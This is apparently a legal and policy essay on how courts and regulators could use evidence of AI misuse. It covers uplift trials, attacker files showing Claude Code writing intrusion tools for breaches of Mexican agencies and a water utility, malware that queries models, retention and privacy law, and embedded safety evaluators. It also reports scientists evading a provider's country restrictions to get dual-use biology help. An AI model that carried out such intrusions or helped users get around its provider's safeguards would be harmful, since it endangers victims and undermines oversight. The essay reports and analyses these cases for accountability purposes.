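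*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, published November 2026) reports a trial in which AI had a large effect on how well people attacked a network. The trial paired 40 people by their experience in penetration testing, the authorized hacking of a system to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair, chosen at random, used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, while the other worked without any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same test network. The people with AI found an average of 15.3 security problems, against 5.6 for the others, and 13 of the 20 found problems on internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without AI. The best individual score came from someone working without AI. The same AI system running alone found 22 problems but never reached the internal network.

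A trial of 2025 chatbots could badly mislead a regulator writing a rule in December 2026, because the regulator needs to know what current agents add. But if a court is hearing a case about a theft in October 2025, the older RAND trial is the better evidence, because the court needs to know what the models of that month added.

### From an average to one victim

A controlled trial measures an average effect, but a plaintiff has to prove what caused one particular injury. Courts have faced the same problem in drug and chemical cases, and some ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. A federal appeals court used this test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects and a drug for morning sickness.

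In the trial by Yu and colleagues, people with AI reached the internal network 13 ÷ 3, or about 4.3, times as often as people without it. If 3 of the 13 would have got there anyway, the other 10, or 77 percent, succeeded because of the AI. For a risk ratio R, the share of successes due to the AI is (R − 1) ÷ R, which passes 50 percent once R is above 2. The laboratory trial's estimate of 1.4 gives a share of only about 30 percent.

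The 77 percent figure is uncertain. With only 20 people in each group, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 13, by a rough calculation that ignores the matching of pairs. At the low end, AI would account for only about a third of the successes. The participants were also testers with permission to attack a network, and a real thief may be more or less skilled.

A bigger problem for a plaintiff is that the comparison group had no language model. A hacker whom one provider refuses can usually try another or download an open-weight model. The trial therefore estimates what AI adds, while a lawsuit against one provider concerns what that provider's carelessness adds, which may be much less. A more useful trial would give the comparison group whatever a refused attacker could realistically use instead.

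AI companies could run such trials more easily than anyone else, but the results might help people who sue them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' risks or disclose what they find. RAND's trial team wants regulators to require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. This requirement would help with disclosure, but a company could still design a weak trial.

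### Files recovered from attackers

Evidence about a particular attack can come from the attacker's own machines. In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from a hacker who had broken into Mexican government systems. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the campaign hit nine agencies and that the stolen data included 195 million identities with tax records. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, Gambit obtained the hacker's standing instructions to Claude Code and the file that set out its permissions.

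Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined more than 350 of the files for a related attack on a water utility. *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's models mainly analyzed the data that came back. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program and kept improving it during the break-in, which cut days or weeks of work to hours. Without specific guidance, it also identified a server that might lead to the equipment that runs the water system. Claude's attempts to guess the password failed, and Dragos found no sign that anyone reached that equipment.

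The server is probably the best evidence in the case for the fifth step. The hacker had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it, so he might well not have targeted it without Claude. But the attempt failed, so nobody can claim damages for harm to the water system. The thefts of data from government agencies did cause harm, but Dragos found that the techniques were familiar, and a more patient hacker might have carried out the thefts with public tools.

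AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes how a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in early 2026. On a server the attacker had left open to the public, Amazon found files that included attack plans written by AI and the attacker's own notes. The notes recorded repeated failures whenever a target had no easy weakness. The attacker couldn't fix an attack that went wrong or adapt when conditions differed from the plan.

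Notes like these are useful because they show how capable the attacker was when the AI's plan did not work. Amazon concluded that operating at his scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. The other cause was the victims' own poor security, since he got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords. A device owner who sued an AI provider would probably face the argument that its own carelessness should reduce or defeat the claim.

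Unlike a provider's log, attackers' files can cover several companies' models at once. They may also exist where no provider has a record, as with zero data retention or an open-weight model. For *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), the security group Cisco Talos collected prompt logs from attackers' computers that were running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

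Investigators usually have less evidence. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, inferred the use of AI in two Latin American campaigns partly from scripts with numbered versions and file names such as "exploit_careful." In one campaign, the attackers tried nine versions of a tool within two hours. People also number their drafts, so this is weak evidence on its own. The other campaign left a better clue, since one of the attackers' servers was running a chat program for language models. Even that does not establish which commands a model wrote. Attackers can also fake or hide such signs.

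### Malware that calls a model

Some malware sends requests to a model while it runs, so its code is evidence that AI was part of the attack. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Google announced what it described as the first known use of such malware in a real attack. One program, PromptSteal, queries an openly available model hosted on Hugging Face for the commands it needs to collect files from a victim's computer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, used PromptSteal.

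An expert could test the model's role by running a copy of such a program in isolation and blocking its requests to the model. If it then collects nothing, that program needed the model. But the attackers could have written the commands into the program themselves, as malware authors have done for decades, so the test would not prove that the victim would have been safe without AI. Finding such a program doesn't prove that it harmed anyone, either. Google found another, PromptFlux, among files uploaded to a malware-scanning service.

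### Verizon's breach report

Verizon's annual study of data breaches puts a provider's records beside evidence from victims. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (Verizon, 2026) reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time, and that AI had cut the time attackers need from months to hours. The blog post *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst* describes a section of the study on 793 malicious users of Claude, all of whom Anthropic had acted against. Anthropic has confirmed that it published part of its study of 832 banned accounts in that section, so the same selection problems apply.

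News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026) reports that Verizon judged AI's main effect so far to be "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect," but warned that this could soon be obsolete. Verizon's judgment is useful background for an expert witness or a regulator. It can't settle a lawsuit, because a match between the techniques in banned accounts and those in breaches does not connect any particular account to any particular breach.

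### One theft with all three kinds of evidence

An invented case shows how a lawyer could combine logs, forensics and a trial. A thief buys a stolen password and gets into a payroll company's network. For three days he tries to reach its main database and fails. On the fourth morning he gives the problem to an AI agent, which writes a working tool within two hours. He uses it to copy 60,000 people's bank details. That evening the company replaces all its passwords, as it had been planning to do for weeks.

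The provider's log contains the thief's request, the tool and the database's responses. The company's records show the three days of failed attempts, a file with the same digital fingerprint as the agent's tool, and the data leaving. Police later seize the thief's laptop and find a note that he was about to give up and a conversation in which another company's model refused to help. An expert cites a trial of models from the same period, in which 12 percent of people with similar skills succeeded without AI and 48 percent succeeded with it.

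The ratio is 4, so AI would account for 75 percent of successes among people like the thief. He had already failed for three days, which suggests that he was less likely than most of them to succeed alone, and he had only until that evening. The provider can still argue that he would have found a different model. The refusal on his laptop weakens that argument but doesn't defeat it, because he might have turned to an open-weight model next. A jury could reasonably find that the agent's help was more likely than not a but-for cause of the theft. To hold the provider responsible, it would also have to find that reasonable safeguards would have stopped that help.

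| Legal use | Is this evidence enough? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation or ordering documents | Yes, far more than enough | Nothing |
| FTC rule against an unfair practice | No | Proof of a widespread pattern |
| Law restricting speech, under *Turner* | No | Proof that the harm is general and that the law would reduce it, even though thieves could switch models |
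| FTC order against unfairness | Perhaps | Similar cases, and proof that benefits do not outweigh the injury |
| FTC order against deception | Only with a misleading claim | A claim by the provider that its model blocks such requests |
| EU measures to reduce a risk | No | An official evaluation that raises a serious concern of systemic risk |
| Damages from the provider for negligence | Probably for the AI's part in the theft | Proof that the provider owed a duty and broke it, and that more care would have prevented the theft |
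| Convicting the thief | Very likely | Nothing about the AI, since his crime does not depend on it |

The company's negligence claim could still fail on duty of care, because its losses are financial and US courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty to economic injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. An agent that breaks into a payroll database seems to fit that description, although here it acted on a thief's instructions.

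## Privacy limits and access for outside inspectors

A phishing victim may need two months to find out that a chatbot wrote the email that fooled her. By then the provider may have deleted the conversation, as it promised its customers. Deletion protects the sender of the email, but also millions of people who have told a chatbot about an illness, a divorce or a debt. Privacy rules therefore limit what a provider can keep, who can read it and who can demand a copy.

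### How long providers keep conversations

The table shows the retention periods in the three largest providers' published terms as of late 2025. Companies revise these terms often, and a lawyer needs the version in force when the conversation took place.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI needs them for security or legal reasons |
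| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it |
| Claude app | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Up to two years, and classifier scores up to seven |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to two years, and classifier scores up to seven |
| Gemini app | 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them, but detached from the account |
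| Gemini API | 55 days, to detect abuse | No separate period |

Providers tend to keep flagged conversations longest, so the surviving evidence overrepresents cases that a classifier caught. Even these conversations can be deleted too early to be used in a lawsuit. In California, a person usually has two years to sue over a physical injury and three years from discovering a fraud. Anthropic may delete a flagged conversation after two years, though it can keep the classifier's score for another five. Google keeps the text of reviewed conversations but removes the link to the user.

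Zero data retention removes the text much sooner. OpenAI must approve business customers for it, and it does not cover features that need stored data, such as files uploaded for later use. Anthropic's terms in late 2025 let it keep the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. A plaintiff might then be able to prove when a classifier flagged a request, but not what the request said. If the customer was committing fraud, it would also have a strong reason to delete its own copy of the request.

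### Who can obtain a conversation under US law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when a company that handles other people's messages may disclose them. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer storage in mind. The Act covers two kinds of business, and chatbot providers do not clearly fit either.

The first is an electronic communication service, such as Gmail, which lets users send and receive messages. A chatbot user also sends and receives messages, but only with the provider's own model. If the provider is the intended recipient, the Act allows it to disclose the message on its own consent, just as the recipient of a letter can show it to others.

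The second is a remote computing service, which stores or processes data for the public and seems closer to a chatbot. But the Act protects the contents only if the company holds them "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and lacks permission to look at them for other purposes. A provider that reads conversations to train its models probably fails this condition. One that reads them only to catch fraudsters has a stronger, though still uncertain, argument that it qualifies.

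A victim's lawsuit could depend on whether the Act applies. If it does, a private party generally cannot subpoena the provider for the contents of a stranger's messages, because the Act has no exception for civil lawsuits. The victim would have to sue the account holder and ask the judge to order that person to hand over the conversation or consent to its release. This is little use if she doesn't know who he is. However, the provider can give a private party records that reveal no content, such as the name on the account and the addresses used to log in, so she could identify the sender first and then seek the text.

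The Act treats the government differently, letting police obtain the contents of users' conversations with a warrant. A provider may also volunteer them in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, which is consistent with OpenAI's policy of warning the police. Agencies such as the FTC have less access because they cannot get search warrants. The Act's text lets them use a subpoena for some stored content if the customer receives notice, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over emails. If courts extend that ruling to chatbots, the FTC could demand a provider's policies and total number of bans but not its users' conversations.

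Classifier scores might or might not count as contents under the Act, which defines contents to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message. A score of 0.97 for bank fraud arguably fits that definition.

### European limits on purpose and storage

Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for specified purposes. It may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with those purposes, or keep it in identifiable form for longer than they require. A provider can probably justify checking conversations for fraud as a "legitimate interest" under Article 6, but keeping everyone's conversations for ten years in case a court later wants some of them would be much harder to justify.

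Under the GDPR, a company can refuse a user's request to erase data that it needs to establish or defend a legal claim. Article 15 also gives people a right to a copy of their own data, so a person harmed by a chatbot's answers can ask for the conversation without suing.

The GDPR can allow an AI provider to give a phishing victim another person's data, but it does not require the provider to do so. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar request in *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), under the law that preceded the GDPR. A taxi passenger in Riga had opened a door into a passing trolleybus, and the transport company asked the police for his address so that it could sue him. The Court held that EU law did not oblige the police to disclose the address but allowed national law to require it. A victim of AI misuse may therefore find it easier to get such data in some member states than in others.

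A European law that ordered AI providers to keep all conversations could be struck down. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that had made telecom companies store records of everyone's calls and messages for between six months and two years. Those records showed who had contacted whom but not what they had said, so a duty to store the text of every chat would intrude further on privacy.

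### When a provider searches for the government

A US law requiring AI providers to monitor for fraud and report what they find could make the evidence harder to use in a criminal trial, even if lawmakers passed it to get better evidence.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, and courts can exclude evidence from a search that violated it. A provider can scan conversations on its own service for its own reasons and give the police what it finds. But if the government compelled or directed the search, the company may count as the government's agent, and would then normally need a warrant.

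*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) suggests that government pressure short of compulsion can be enough to make a private search count as a government search. Federal rules required railroads to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed tests after certain lesser events. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because the government had done "more than adopt a passive position toward the underlying private conduct." The government had removed legal obstacles to the tests, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a right to see the results.

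In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email with the fingerprint of a known abuse image, and AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). An analyst there opened the email and all four images. Judge Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent, and that it had searched more than AOL had. The prosecution eventually kept its evidence because the courts found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

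In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched the digital fingerprints of four of the defendant's email attachments to those of known files, and Google reported them without any employee looking at them. A police officer then opened the attachments without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because the officer had learned more than Google knew, and it vacated the conviction. Two other appeals courts had allowed similar evidence, reasoning that a fingerprint match makes a file's contents almost certain.

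A fraud classifier provides far less certainty. If a provider forwards a flagged chat that no employee has read, and a detective opens it without a warrant, the defendant could rely on *Wilson*, and even the courts that disagreed with *Wilson* might side with him. It is safer for the provider's reviewer to read the conversation first, as OpenAI's reviewers do, or for the detective to use the report to get a warrant.

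Congress requires companies to report child abuse material, but the statute expressly does not require them to search for it. Laws on AI incidents could follow the same pattern, because a duty to report known misuse is much less risky for prosecutors than a duty to scan every chat.

A mistake here would mostly harm criminal cases against users. Courts rarely exclude evidence from civil lawsuits on Fourth Amendment grounds, and a defendant can challenge a search only if it intruded on his own privacy interest. A provider sued by a victim could not exclude a third party's log by arguing that the search violated the third party's rights.

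### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

*New York Times v. OpenAI* shows how far a US court may go in overriding a provider's deletion policy. The Times sued in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and they worried that users who got it to do so would delete the evidence.

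On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and much of the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that complying would break its promises to hundreds of millions of people. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, and Wang formally lifted it on October 9, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

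The second dispute was over what the publishers could read. They had first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had proposed a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. Wang rejected this offer on November 7 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing details that identified users. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. The judges thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the material gave users enough protection. Their decisions were based on relevance and privacy, so they don't resolve the doubt about the Stored Communications Act.

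A random sample of 20 million conversations would be excellent evidence for a regulator. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a request for a phishing email, the sample would contain about 200 of them, give or take 28, including those that no classifier had flagged. The sample would be of very little help to a particular victim. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, there would be a one in a thousand chance that the sample included the one that produced the email she received, and even then the sender's name would be missing.

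Copyright claims are also unusually well suited to evidence from chat logs. If ChatGPT reproduced an article, the output itself may be the infringement, and the plaintiff can find it in the logs.

### What Clio removes

Providers would prefer to learn about misuse without anyone reading millions of chats. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024), is the best-documented attempt. It works in four steps:

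1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the language and the task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each description of a task into a list of numbers, so that similar tasks have similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into clusters.
3. A model examines examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. The system discards clusters with too few users or conversations.
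4. A model checks the descriptions for private information and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which an analyst can browse.

In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the team already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy.

Suppose a provider publishes a cluster of 3,000 conversations called "write account security notices from banks". A regulator would learn that people often ask for such emails, which could help to prove a widespread pattern. A court would need at least three things that the published cluster no longer contains. Without users' identities, nobody can say who wrote to the victim. Without the exact wording, nobody can compare the conversations with the email she received. And once the original conversations are deleted, the other side cannot recheck whether the requests came from fraudsters, banks' own staff or both.

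The minimum cluster size protects individuals, since publishing a cluster of two people with a rare disease could identify them. But it would also hide two people asking about a rare poison, so this method of publishing results is least likely to show requests that are rare and extremely dangerous.

The company can avoid these losses internally. Anthropic's investigators have used Clio on live cases, which is only useful if they can trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts behind it. The provider can therefore have both the overview and the evidence, while outsiders receive only the overview.

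### Inspection without publication

The main solution proposed for the privacy problem is to let a few trusted outsiders see the evidence and publish only their conclusions. Stein and Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued for outside access to usage data in *Safe beyond sale* (2024). They noted that credit card companies already give anonymized payment data to the UK's statistics office. They also warned that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom, which is a reason to use independent inspectors instead of officials.

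AI companies began admitting such inspectors in the fall of 2026, but mainly to examine how the models behave. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members have Anthropic equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

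The newer arrangement is a real improvement on the earlier terms, under which Anthropic could have blocked a review altogether. Anthropic made no redactions to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed an internal document from August under those earlier terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, under the newer arrangement, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

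That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It is less clear whether METR's access extends to misuse data. Employee-like access doesn't necessarily include customers' conversations, because few employees can read them.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are to work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the scope as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use." That description does not include misuse by customers. The assessors receive monitoring records and "flagged behaviors," but these concern what OpenAI's models did, not what its users did.

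| Arrangement | Who may redact or delay | Are misuse data in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic may require redactions in set categories, but has no veto | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions and delays | No, the subject is whether models subvert their developers' controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions and delays, and bars results on internal-only models | No, the subject is OpenAI's alignment tests |
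| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions and delays | No, the subject is a large training run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions and delays | No, the subject is what happens inside models during training |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Depends on each company's contract | Not settled |

The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI would matter if an assessor found something relevant to a lawsuit. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. A plaintiff could use that attestation against OpenAI under Rule 801(d)(2). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

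Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar safeguard. The public will see nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December, including to at least one of these internal models. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment for the pilot and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

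Critics think these arrangements are too narrow even for their own purposes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

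By early December the dispute had reached the assessors. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. An outsider can't tell who is right about the agreement, but the episode shows that a company can limit an inspection by narrowing its scope, even if it redacts nothing from the report.

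### Auditors under the White House accord

The auditors that AI companies promised the White House could have a broader task. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). At a meeting on December 3, they agreed on dates. By December 31, each company must have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

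"Model safety" could include how well a company catches fraudsters, or only how the model behaves in tests. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and carries no penalty for a missed deadline. A contract between the auditor and the company will therefore largely determine what the auditor can read and what the company can remove from the report.

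If the government later makes these audits compulsory and tells auditors to read users' private chats, the auditors would look a lot like government agents under *Skinner*. The railroad workers in that case still lost. The Court found the tests reasonable without a warrant because their purpose was to prevent accidents, not to prosecute anyone. An audit that produces only totals and never passes a user's name to the police would have a similar defense.

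In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on auditors. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, and that auditors have no settled methods for assessing whether AI might escape human control. This is less of a problem for misuse data. Reviewers can disagree about whether a chat was an attempt at fraud, but they can write down a definition, label the same chats separately and report how often they agreed.

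Her argument is still strong in court. Under Rule 705, an expert witness may have to disclose the facts behind an opinion when the other side's lawyer asks. An auditor whose best evidence is redacted could not just ask the jury to trust her. A regulator deciding whether to open an investigation, however, could act on the conclusion alone.

A private confidentiality agreement does not usually prevent a court from ordering disclosure of the redacted material. A plaintiff could subpoena an evaluator's notes, although Rule 45 lets the judge block the subpoena if the notes contain trade secrets or if the evaluator is an outside expert whose study did not concern the events in dispute.

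### Keeping, sealing and sampling

A preservation duty is the most urgent remedy, because inspectors cannot examine deleted chats. US companies already have to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but routine deletion on day 30, before anyone has complained, does not violate that duty. If a provider carelessly loses electronic records after the duty begins, Rule 37(e) allows a judge to make up for the harm to the other side's case. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavorable to the provider, require proof that the provider meant to deprive the other side of them.

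The order in the Times case solved this by preserving nearly everything, at the expense of the privacy of people who had no part in the dispute. A narrower duty would provide most of the benefit. A law could make providers keep the full log of any account they ban for fraud, violence or hacking until the time limit for a lawsuit has passed, and let a victim who can identify a suspicious message ask for related records to be frozen. The police can already have records preserved for 90 days and then renew the request, but a private victim has to persuade a company that may have no obligation to her. Neither change would help with accounts that the provider never noticed.

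Courts can seal evidence that is too private or dangerous to publish. A judge can restrict a log to the lawyers and their experts, or read it alone before deciding whether the other side may have it. Unlike a Clio cluster, a sealed log includes the exact words and the user's identity, and the opposing expert can check both. Microsoft could have filed under seal the prompts and images that it left out of its public complaint against Storm-2139. However, other victims learn nothing from a sealed file, and US courts require good reasons before they decide a case on evidence the public cannot see.

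Random audits would serve regulators best, and could also correct the bias in ban counts. An outside auditor would draw the sample from all stored conversations, have reviewers label it on the company's premises, and publish the totals, definitions and error rate. The auditor would then lock away the sample for a fixed period so that a second team could repeat the work if a court or agency doubted the result. The GDPR leaves some room for this because it treats statistical work as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, if the company protects the people concerned.

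Six companies are choosing auditors this month, and they could write such a sample into the contracts. The sample would cost far less than keeping every chat. The auditor would need a separate arrangement for customers with zero data retention, perhaps with reviewers examining a sample on the customer's own systems.

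## Catastrophic risks that leave no record of harm

A random audit could estimate how many people use a chatbot for fraud, but not how many will die in an AI-assisted epidemic, because nobody is known to have caused one. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about events like this, including biological attacks, attacks on power grids and models that escape human control, but providers' records contain far more about stolen passwords.

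*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) followed an international scientific review in dividing AI's risks into two groups. Scams, child abuse images, sexual images made without consent and privacy violations had already caused clearly documented harm. For biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, the evidence was growing but still unclear. AI-enabled hacking has since caused documented harm too. In one of the thefts that Anthropic described in September 2026, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

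Fraud and data theft are easy to document because they happen every day, victims complain, and banks and security firms record the losses. An attack that killed thousands of people would be rare, and its planners would hide their preparations. The investigation afterward might produce the first complete record.

### Five cases from biology

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains some of the best public monitoring data on a catastrophic risk. It describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for dual-use research, which could help someone develop a medicine or a weapon. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. The users got around Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries by using resellers or disguised accounts. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries. They are working scientists, and the company does not assert that they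 intended harm.

| Subject of the research | Help from Claude | Signs of work beyond the chat |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Classifiers blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents | The later documents suggested that the project had gone beyond a proposal |
| Bird flu in mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing, from older and weaker models | The data suggested that the group probably had virus samples |
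| The family of viruses that includes smallpox | A complete grant application in about an hour | The application described access to high-security laboratories |
| Animal venoms | A catalog of venom molecules and software to design new ones | State support, but no reported laboratory work |
| Toxins | Redesign of toxins by computer, and progress reports | State support, but no reported laboratory work |

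Anthropic has good records of the requests, except where traffic went through services that store no prompts. It also knows what Claude answered, which ranged from refusals to substantial help. It is much less certain about how people used those answers. A scientist may well have submitted the grant application that Claude wrote, but Anthropic does not report that anyone made a dangerous organism with Claude's help or that anyone was injured.

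There is little evidence of how much difference the AI made. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help, which is consistent with the models involved being weak. For the other cases, Anthropic does not estimate what the scientists could have done without the AI. The trials that measured uplift among novices are a poor guide here because these users were trained researchers with colleagues and laboratories.

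A prosecutor would also need to prove purpose, because US federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon but exempts genuine research and other peaceful purposes. Chats are weak evidence of purpose. Anthropic notes that a sophisticated offender would make the work look beneficial, and that most scientists in the Soviet Union's secret weapons program believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

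Anthropic takes the cases as evidence of covert demand for American models among state-linked researchers, who repeatedly evaded its controls to use them for dual-use work, and "not of the imminence of biological threats." This is a fair reading. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons," which Anthropic does not claim. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release and called the examples "chilling." Five selected cases cannot show how likely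 an attack is, even if they are chilling.

A regulator could still use them. In the EU, for example, they would help to show that biological misuse is reasonably foreseeable.

### What three quiet years can prove

People who doubt the catastrophic risks often point out that no catastrophe has happened. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how long that has been true. Suppose models of a certain ability have been in use for three years without a catastrophe. If catastrophes happen at random, at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3r). Statisticians conventionally reject a rate if it would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. The chance is 5 percent when r is about 1, so three years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above roughly one a year.

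| Chance of a disaster each year | Chance of three years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.7 percent |
| 1 percent | 97 percent |
| 10 percent | 73 percent |
| 50 percent | 12.5 percent |

If the risk of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, there would still be a 97 percent chance of seeing none in three years. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one would be about 40 percent. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

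The absence of a recorded catastrophe is still weak evidence that the risk is low. Someone who initially considered yearly risks of 10 percent and 0.1 percent equally plausible should now assign the lower one a probability of about 58 percent.

Counting conversations instead of years does not help. After a billion conversations without a disaster, the same rule puts the risk below about three in a billion per conversation. At that level of risk, the next billion conversations could still bring about three disasters.

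The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but models keep improving. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, and that it can no longer say this with certainty about its current models. Years without a catastrophe are therefore poor evidence about the risk from newer models.

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Over the whole program, 2 of 135 flights, or about 1.5 percent, ended in disaster. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70 percent.

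### Should regulation wait for evidence?

Nearly everyone in the debate over AI regulation wants policy to be based on evidence, but they disagree about what to do before that evidence is available. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI compared with earlier computer systems. In his view, the discussion of those risks was still based on research questions and hypotheticals.

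Bommasani and 16 other researchers had taken a narrower position earlier that year. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy," which leaves room for lighter measures, and called for incident reporting. Governor Newsom used similar language about evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

Governments have good reasons to be cautious about restricting models. A rule that blocks a model also blocks its use in medicine and security, and it is hard to repeal once companies and agencies have organized themselves around it.

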